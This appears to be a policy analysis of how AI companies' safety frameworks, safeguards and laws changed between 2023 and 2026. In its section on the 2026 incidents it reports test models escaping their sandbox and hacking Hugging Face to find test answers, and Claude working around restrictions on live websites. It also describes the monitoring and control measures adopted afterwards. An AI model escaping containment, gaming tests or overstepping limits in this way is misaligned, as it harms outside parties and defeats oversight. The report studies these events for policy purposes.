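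Disasters that changed nothing are also easy to forget, and leaving them out makes disasters look more effective than they are. These errors don't cancel out predictably, but a better sample would avoid most of them. A researcher could list every safety limit that several countries had in force in, say, 1990, record which industries had a serious accident over the next five years, and then check which limits had at least halved. This sample would include the forgotten limits and the ineffective disasters, and would give both missing numbers, the chance of tightening without a disaster and the chance with one. Nobody seems to have done this, perhaps because it would require a lot of tedious work in old government gazettes.

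## Have AI companies' safety frameworks become stricter since 2023?

AI companies' safety frameworks are now old enough for researchers to compare successive versions. When companies have changed an existing promise, they have usually weakened it, although they have also added many new ones. The safeguards Anthropic actually uses have become stricter over the same period. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to have a framework but leave most of its contents to the company.

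### Twelve revisions compared

The most thorough study of the wording is Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), from September of that year. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the frameworks of twelve AI developers in every public version that could be found. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions from those seven. (The pairs do not include OpenAI's 2026 rewrite.)

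Zhu defined a commitment as any statement in which a company undertakes to do something, from "we must" down to "we may". Zhu compared each commitment with its counterpart in the next version and recorded whether it had stayed the same, become stronger, become weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. A change counted only if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what had to happen after a test result. Replacing "will" with "aim to" counted, but rewording a commitment at the same strength did not.

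Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in one of these ways, 230 (75%; 95% confidence interval 70% to 80%) became weaker, disappeared or moved out of the framework.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
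| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver (South Korea), 2024 version to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI, four revisions together | 43 | 23 | 22 |

(The first two columns add up to 307, one more than Zhu's stated total, but the difference is too small to matter.)

The 75% excludes the 173 commitments in the last column, which had no counterpart in the older version. If every addition counts as tightening, 230 of the 479 changes (306 + 173), or 48%, were weakenings, and companies tightened slightly more often than they loosened.

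The 75% figure covers only changes to existing promises, while the 48% figure also counts new promises. If a company drops a promise to stop training under certain conditions and adds three promises to publish reports, all of its changes to existing promises are weakenings, but only one of its four changes overall is. The 75% figure is more useful to anyone relying on an existing promise, because it shows what usually happens when a company revises one. The 48% figure shows whether the framework as a whole gained or lost more commitments.

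Neither figure includes commitments that the companies left unchanged. Of the roughly 537 commitments in the older versions, the companies kept about 43% the same, weakened or removed 43%, and strengthened 14%.

The 48% figure is more relevant to whether the rules tightened, since a new duty can be a form of tightening. But it counts additions generously. Fast tightening requires a substantial new duty, while Zhu counts any new undertaking, including a sentence about what a company "may" do. A third of the additions also came from Meta's revision alone, and without Meta the weakening share rises from 48% to 55%. Only a summary of Naver's 2024 framework is public in English, so some of its "additions" may have been in the original. Another of Zhu's rules raises the weakening share by counting a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Leaving out these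 54 mixed cases lowers the 75% figure to 70%.

### The exceptions and the coding

In three of the twelve revisions, fewer than half of the changes to existing promises weakened them. The share was 38% in DeepMind's move from version 3.0 to 3.1 and 46% in Meta's revision. The third, a small xAI revision in late 2025, weakened one promise and strengthened three.

Counting additions also gives each one the same weight, so a count alone can't show whether Meta's framework became stricter overall. Under its old framework, Meta would not release a model that reached the "high" risk threshold. Under the new one, it can release such a model if it has shown that its safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. Whether the 57 additions make up for this change depends on what they are.

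Zhu used a Claude model to classify the changes and individually checked 244 of the 710 entries. The same model then repeated the classification three times, new instances of it reclassified the disputed entries without seeing earlier answers, and two other Claude models classified a sample of 50. The classifications closely matched on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction.

But no other person classified the changes independently, and the models all came from Anthropic and followed rules Zhu wrote. Anthropic's own policy accounts for 103 of the 230 weakenings. There is no sign that the models favoured Anthropic, but models from one family may make the same mistakes. On the sample of fifty, the two other models put the weakening share at 77% and 78%, against 85% in Zhu's final version. So the direction of the result looks fairly secure, but the exact percentage is less certain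 than the confidence interval suggests.

Readers often can't learn about these changes from the companies' own announcements and changelogs. Zhu found that when companies published an account of a revision, they clearly identified only 36% of the changes. For another 34%, they mentioned the topic without explaining what they had done, and they left out the remaining 30%. DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger level partly by AI progress reaching about twice its 2020–2024 rate. When it removed the "2x", it announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings, although they completely left out almost equal shares of each.

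### How demanding are the frameworks?

A framework can drop some commitments and still be strict, so it matters how strict the frameworks are as well as how they have changed. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and the Canadian company Cohere lowest at 8%.

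Siméon Campos, one of the companies' best-known critics, co-wrote the study and led the earlier paper that its criteria come from. The scores therefore measure how far the companies meet a standard that he helped to set. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field, and they published their reasons for all 780 scores. They scored what the companies had written rather than what the companies had done.

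By late 2025, two years after Campos first complained about this, all twelve companies still scored below 25% on defining the risk they would accept. Most scored close to zero on looking for unknown dangers. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which made it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept its word.

A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was largest for governance, which includes measures such as having a senior risk officer or an internal audit. The best existing governance practices would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Banks have used these practices for decades, and adopting them does not require solving any open research problem.

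### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's policy is the oldest of the frameworks and probably the most copied. In the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

Anthropic softened this promise earlier than people generally remember. Under version 2.0, of October 2024, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would "act promptly" to reduce the risk in the meantime. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance as those safeguards. Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Version 2.2 kept a narrower promise. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training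 until that security was in place.

Other changes in version 2.0 are harder to judge. Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It admitted that it had missed the old deadline by three days and argued that the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality tests. It also replaced detailed lists of ASL-3 safeguards with descriptions of what the safeguards had to achieve. Both changes gave the company more freedom, but they may also have improved its tests and safeguards. Anthropic made other parts of the policy stricter by adding a danger threshold for models that could speed up AI research and requiring a positive argument that each model was far enough below its thresholds.

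Anthropic then made two smaller revisions in the spring of 2025. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In May it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop, whereas before it had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

Anthropic made the largest change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its safety framework removed the implied promise to pause on its own whenever it could not keep risks acceptably low. The company now lists what it plans to do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved protecting a model's weights against theft by governments to the second list.

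Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still makes some conditional promises in an appendix. The company will delay a highly capable model that it cannot show to be safe if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and that Anthropic's are worse. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies.

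Anthropic replaced the old promise with new reporting duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risks. It must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals against which it grades itself, though the goals are "not hard commitments". Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

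Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, with mixed effects. In April it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission, demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. In July it required itself to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report. But it also stopped promising the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, promising it instead to at least 200 employees.

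### Was Anthropic right to drop it?

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting its framework. First, its tests could no longer show that the risk from a model was low, but they could not show that it was high either, so the case for asking others to act was weak. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company acting alone might be unable to put in place the safeguards planned for the next levels. If Anthropic stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace.

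Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave more weight to the old policy's effects inside the company. Preparing for ASL-3 had given staff a clear and urgent goal. But the next level was generally understood to require stopping government-backed attackers, and he saw no way to do that within about two years without a pause, possibly one lasting years. Staff could either gamble on unlikely solutions or hope that models would not reach the threshold soon. He also worried that the policy distorted risk assessment, because anyone who concluded that a model had reached the threshold would be imposing an enormous burden on the company.

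The critics' best argument, made by Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else, whereas a long report that finds the risk too high and justifies going ahead will attract much less attention. They also note that the old promise made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. They add that other companies may follow Anthropic in loosening their promises without adopting its reports, and that the company still largely assesses its own work.

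Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, nevertheless mildly favoured the rewrite. They had never thought a pause very likely. The old policy also contained an escape clause, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Many readers still understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them, which is why critics such as Zvi Mowshowitz felt betrayed.

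Both sides may be right. A promise that the company would not have kept probably offered less assurance than it seemed to, and admitting this is better than pretending otherwise. But an if-then commitment is useful only if the company still keeps it when the condition is met and keeping it is burdensome. Anthropic removed its most burdensome one while its leaders thought they might reach the relevant threshold within two years.

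Anthropic took less than nine months to report meeting the threshold for AI systems that take over so much AI research that progress doubles in speed. On 5 November 2026, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing five days later that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

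Under the current policy, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, full records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and an outside review, but not to a pause. The old policy had a very similar threshold, and if Karnofsky is right about what people understood it to require, Anthropic would have had to stop or use the escape clause. Anthropic has since reworded the threshold more than once, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the rewrite had consequences.

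The new outside review has also had its first trial. METR was free to disagree with Anthropic in public, and it did. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of the reasons for METR's conclusion.

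### Did the safeguards in use become stricter?

A company can weaken its written promises while improving its safety practices. The best test of those practices is ASL-3, the stricter set of safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025, twenty months after its first safety policy. Its protections against misuse are meant to stop people with modest skills and resources from making chemical or biological weapons.

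In October 2024 Anthropic described four planned layers of defense against misuse. The company would control who could use a model with fewer restrictions. Separate AI models, called classifiers, would screen requests and answers as they appeared and block dangerous ones. Slower monitoring would look for patterns the classifiers had missed. Staff would find and block jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions. To protect the model's weights, the company also limited how fast data could leave its systems. The weight files are so large that, under this limit, a thief would need a long time to copy them out.

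Anthropic activated the safeguards without an accident or proof of danger, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no convincing evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic was acting on forecast harm, and it moved faster than OSHA did in almost every case.

The policy seems to have caused the improvement. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without a very similar policy, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. He is an insider defending a policy he helped design, but he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, and he thinks the focus on protecting model weights may have drawn attention away from more ordinary security work.

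The safeguards have since grown stronger in at least one respect. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes. It met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company assessed this itself, by comparing a new automated system's results with those of its bug bounty programmes between April and September.

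In version 3, Anthropic also promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections regardless of what its competitors do. Williams and Freund found that the rewrite did not lower any existing safeguards and weakened only promises about future ones. Anthropic says some other companies have introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons.

There are two reasons not to overstate the added protection. Anthropic met a standard that it had already made easier, first by making the requirements less specific and then by excluding more insiders from the threats it had to guard against. The models also became far more capable over the same period, so some of the extra protection may only have kept the total risk from rising, as with American reactors in the 1970s.

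ASL-3 also differs from most tightening in other industries because Anthropic was carrying out its 2023 if-then commitment, not making the rule stricter. The first version of its framework therefore worked roughly as supporters had hoped at the one threshold where compliance was manageable. Anthropic described the burden of ASL-3 as reasonable but expected that the burden of higher levels might not be.

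Anthropic has also taken precautions that its policy does not require. In late November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable.

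Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so investors did not seem to object. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a general pause infeasible and undesirable. A six-week delay is a real disadvantage in a close race, but it is voluntary, so the company can end it.

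### From voluntary policy to law

While companies were loosening their promises, governments were turning the practice of having a framework into a duty.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks, keep a framework, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
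| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The European Code is voluntary, but the Act binds developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and signing the Code is one way to show that they comply. A signatory must review its framework at least once a year. Whenever it updates the framework, it must record how and why, and send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The Code's substantive requirements also go further than those of the American laws, because a signatory may proceed with a model only if it judges the severe risks acceptable, though the company largely sets the criteria for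 that judgment.

California's law requires large developers of the most capable models to describe publicly how they test for catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to be close to California's law. The act also adds a state office to oversee developers.

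No AI disaster prompted any of the three laws. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them after ChatGPT became popular. California's legislators relied on a report by experts the governor had asked for advice, which based its argument on evidence about where the technology was heading. Judging by their stated reasons, the laws are meant to prevent predicted harms, and the technology's sudden commercial success helped bring them about.

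The legal requirements also came quickly. California's law took effect 27 months after Anthropic published the first framework. The offshore drilling code took 17 years to become compulsory, and did so only after a blowout. On this point, events fit Hubinger's prediction, since a voluntary practice became a legal duty within a few years and without an accident.

The stricter proposals failed, however. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and exposed them to lawsuits if they neglected to prevent a catastrophe. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's changes removed that ban. Both states kept the requirement that developers publish a plan but dropped the limits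 on what they could release.

The laws that passed could even encourage companies to make weaker promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Legally, the safest response is to promise less, or to put the promises in a document the law doesn't cover. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so breaking its better-known voluntary policy may not break the law.

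xAI's revision of June 2026 shows what the change can look like. The company had previously promised to release a model only if it lied less than half the time on a particular test of honesty. That was an undemanding limit, but anyone could check it. The new text replaced it with a general statement that xAI applies acceptance criteria, with a margin of security, to each risk it has identified, which is close to the language of the European Code.

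Zhu compared revisions before and after California's law took effect in January 2026 and found little difference. Companies weakened 78% of the existing promises they changed before that date and 72% of those they changed afterwards. Six revisions in each period are too few to show whether the law had any effect.

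## What did the AI incidents of 2026 change?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computer systems. The intrusion hurt nobody and did limited damage, so it is best classed as a near miss. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the intrusion a "warning shot". OpenAI changed how it trains and tests models within weeks, and Anthropic restricted its own tests in October after a series of smaller incidents. Governments received many proposals, but none had become binding by early December.

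### From the intrusion to the training pause

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. It reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent was its own. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release.

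The models obtained a limited amount of private data, and OpenAI said none of it belonged to its own customers. Hugging Face did suffer a break-in, so one could also call this a small accident. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that the day before this announcement, OpenAI had described a separate case in which a pre-release model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI had paused that model.

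OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed models reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the security staff dealt with a related outage and fixed the faults they knew about. They let the tests resume because the managers in charge did not know how much the models had been doing. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of these signs. The warnings changed little until the models had harmed an outsider, much as the engineer's memo at Babcock & Wilcox changed nothing before the Three Mile Island accident.

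After the intrusion, OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each kind of work before letting that work resume. It also deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

On 7 August OpenAI gave a second reason for caution. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could no longer rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, uses this level for the most dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra had played no part in the July intrusion.

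OpenAI published the fullest statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, on 18 August 2026. The company had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It now required monitoring for much of its internal work and promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework.

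### What the monitoring requires

The monitoring requirement is the most concrete of the new rules. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it generates each small piece of text and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorized access. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. After the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

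The rule covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that also took part in the Hugging Face break-in. For Astra, it covers every use of tools. Before July, OpenAI had monitored many of its training runs, but not the tests that led to the break-in. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

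OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors, though the figure varies a lot by task. Inference is the computing a model does when it produces text or takes actions. If a model under test uses 100 hours of chip time, the monitors use about 20 more. OpenAI also does a great deal of computing that the rule doesn't cover, so Constantin (2026) overstates the share in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* by writing, "That is a fifth of the machine". Monitoring is a recurring expense that will grow with the amount of training, whereas investigating the break-in was a one-time expense. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) thought the computing for the investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

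### The framework that has not appeared

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April of that year and was still in force in the summer of 2026. Constantin reports that most of its content goes back to 2023 and that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted its models. In its August announcement, OpenAI gave no date for a replacement and said little about its contents, except that it would cover training as well as release.

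OpenAI released Astra without waiting for the new framework, sixteen days after announcing the rewrite. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company concluded on 1 September that the model was Critical, the first it had rated so highly, and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI argued that Astra's safeguards were good enough. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test, based on the July intrusion, that gave models very hard or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement on the behaviour that caused the incident. But OpenAI designed the test to look for a failure it already knew about, and it has said that future incidents may not resemble this one.

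On 28 September OpenAI went further in principle with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of full, evidence-based argument about a system's risks that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify such practices.

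OpenAI seems not to have published the new Preparedness Framework by early December. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, but no new framework. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards. It now trains models in environments with no internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. The August rule still gives them 30 minutes to decide whether an alert is false.

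The delay matters because a blog post is easier to abandon than a published framework, which California's law obliges a developer to follow. In May 2026, before the incidents, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the laws of California and the European Union. It is unclear whether either law would stop the company from dropping a monitoring rule announced only in a blog post.

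There is also some evidence that OpenAI was weakening its safety work at the time. The Financial Times reported that in July the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Anthropic's incidents

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

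In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times covered the case in October, and the police called it "unacceptable" that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller and older models, so a rule that applies only above a threshold of dangerous capability, as most if-then commitments do, would probably have missed the incident.

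### Did the incidents cause the changes?

OpenAI gave both the intrusion and Astra's abilities as reasons for its August changes. It stressed that the new measures were part of a wider tightening as models improved, as well as a response to the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has a reason to prefer this account, because it makes the company look better prepared. But the two causes can be roughly separated by looking at the dates and scope of each rule.

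OpenAI tightened security for Astra because of a forecast. Its April 2025 framework already required safeguards during the development of any Critical model, so the company would have had to apply them even if the July intrusion had never happened. This was an if-then commitment, like the one Anthropic kept when it activated ASL-3.

OpenAI might eventually have extended its monitoring to less capable models anyway, but it probably would not have done so that August without the intrusion. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level below Critical, so the rule for Critical models did not apply to Sol. The prototype behind most of the intrusion was about the same size as Sol. Nobody was monitoring the prototype in those tests because the company had underestimated what it could do, as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters. The new requirement starts at Sol's level and closes the gap that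 the intrusion exposed.

The two-week pause also looks mainly like a response to the incident. OpenAI says the pause came after the intrusion and gave staff time to make its training systems more secure. The company held back its largest run for longer, until 28 August. That run was for future versions of Astra, so both causes probably contributed to that delay.

| Change | Announced | Main cause |
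|---|---|---|
| Research runs with code or internet tools stopped, then checked one by one | July and August | Incident |
| Stricter security and full monitoring for Astra | 7 August | Forecast |
| Two-week pause in some training | 18 August | Mostly the incident |
| Monitoring of models at or above Sol's level | 18 August | Incident |
| Largest training run held back until 28 August | 18 August | Both |
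| Rewrite of the Preparedness Framework | 18 August, not yet published | Both |
| Live internet access suspended in Anthropic's internal evaluations | 9 October | Incidents |

The two causes were not fully independent, because the intrusion also made the forecast more believable. OpenAI wrote in its first statement that earlier tests had shown models sustaining long cyber operations, and that the incident implied these "theoretical capabilities" also worked in real-world settings. A laboratory score suggests that a model could attack a real company, and a break-in removes most of the doubt, so managers are likely to take the score more seriously when a second, more capable model approaches the Critical level three weeks later.

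Political and commercial pressure probably explains another change, the move toward embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in the autumn that AI companies admit them, and Anthropic committed to doing so unilaterally. According to Amodei, the White House then advocated similar steps for the whole industry in an accord on superintelligence. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had investigated the July intrusion and published their own report in August, so the incident may have contributed by making outside scrutiny familiar.

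### What governments were asked to do

The incidents were only one of several reasons for the political proposals that followed. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They were mainly worried about a predicted development, AI systems that build their own successors, though the news from OpenAI may have helped their case.

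OpenAI began to ask for binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, called on 9 September for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to support state laws until Congress acted. A later OpenAI policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, cites the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. It recommends that governments adopt widely agreed safeguards now and strengthen them as models improve. Campos had questioned the same argument for a modest first version in 2023, but OpenAI now applies it to laws.

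Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, from opposite parties, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, the month of the intrusion, and had presumably been drafting it for some time. Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft in Congress, and Politico published that draft on 16 October.

Anthropic's draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The July intrusion did far less harm than that. Under this draft, officials could have used it as evidence of a greater danger, but the incident alone would not have been enough to block a model.

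*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft bill angered safety advocates. They complained that it made a dangerous model harder to block than the FRONTIER Act would, and that it set no standards for the evaluators who would check the companies. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting. Anthropic conceded that its wording there was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

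In November Amodei published a more ambitious outline. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The plan would also limit the speed at which AI could improve itself, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, and the government could block risky training. This time the critics included people who wanted less regulation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

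Sacks's objection has some merit, because large companies can bear audits and delays more easily than small ones. But Anthropic would also have to wait under its own proposal, and it had already delayed part of its next model's training. The objection is also harder to apply to the employees, who were asking for limits on their own employers.

Outside the United States, the proposals were broader and further from being law. In the Paris Call of 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree on a global framework for AI risks within a year. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to seek a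 "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 and has indicated that a British AI bill should come after international principles. On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

By early December 2026, none of these proposals had become binding on AI developers. The laws that did bind them, in California and the European Union, predated the incidents. The most practical new arrangement between governments was a hotline, which Amodei credits to the White House, for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. It places no duty on companies.

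OpenAI announced its new requirements four weeks after admitting responsibility. After the Browns Ferry fire, the American nuclear regulator took about a year to issue guidance and five years to issue a binding rule. It is too early to conclude that governments will not act on the AI incidents, because they have had only four and a half months, and the offshore safety rule took six months after Deepwater Horizon. Governments can act faster, as when President Bush signed the train control law 34 days after the Chatsworth crash, but that crash killed 25 people and the AI incidents of 2026 killed nobody.

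## Does frontier AI share the conditions under which standards tightened early?

AI companies tightened some of their own rules within weeks of the July intrusion, but governments have not yet followed. Whether AI rules will become much stricter before a serious accident depends partly on how closely AI resembles the industries where that has happened. Six conditions recur in the historical cases:

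- People on both sides accept a measure of the harm, such as the lead in a child's blood.
- Firms can afford a substitute or safeguard that lets them stay in business.
- Some authority can tighten the rule without a new law.
- A gatekeeper can shut out firms that lag behind.
- Leading firms gain from stricter rules.
- The stricter rules also bind those firms' rivals.

### Thirteen cases against six conditions

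Standards tightened within about five years without a sudden disaster in the first ten cases in the table, but stayed weak for more than a decade in the last three.

| Case | Agreed measure | Affordable safeguard | Power without a new law | Gatekeeper | Leaders gain | Rivals bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty, 1990 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Car exhaust, 1970 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
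| Lead in petrol, 1985 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Gene splicing, 1976 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Reactors before 1979 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dead satellites, 2022 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Website certificates, 2020 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Small-overlap crash test, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
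| Anaesthesia monitoring, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
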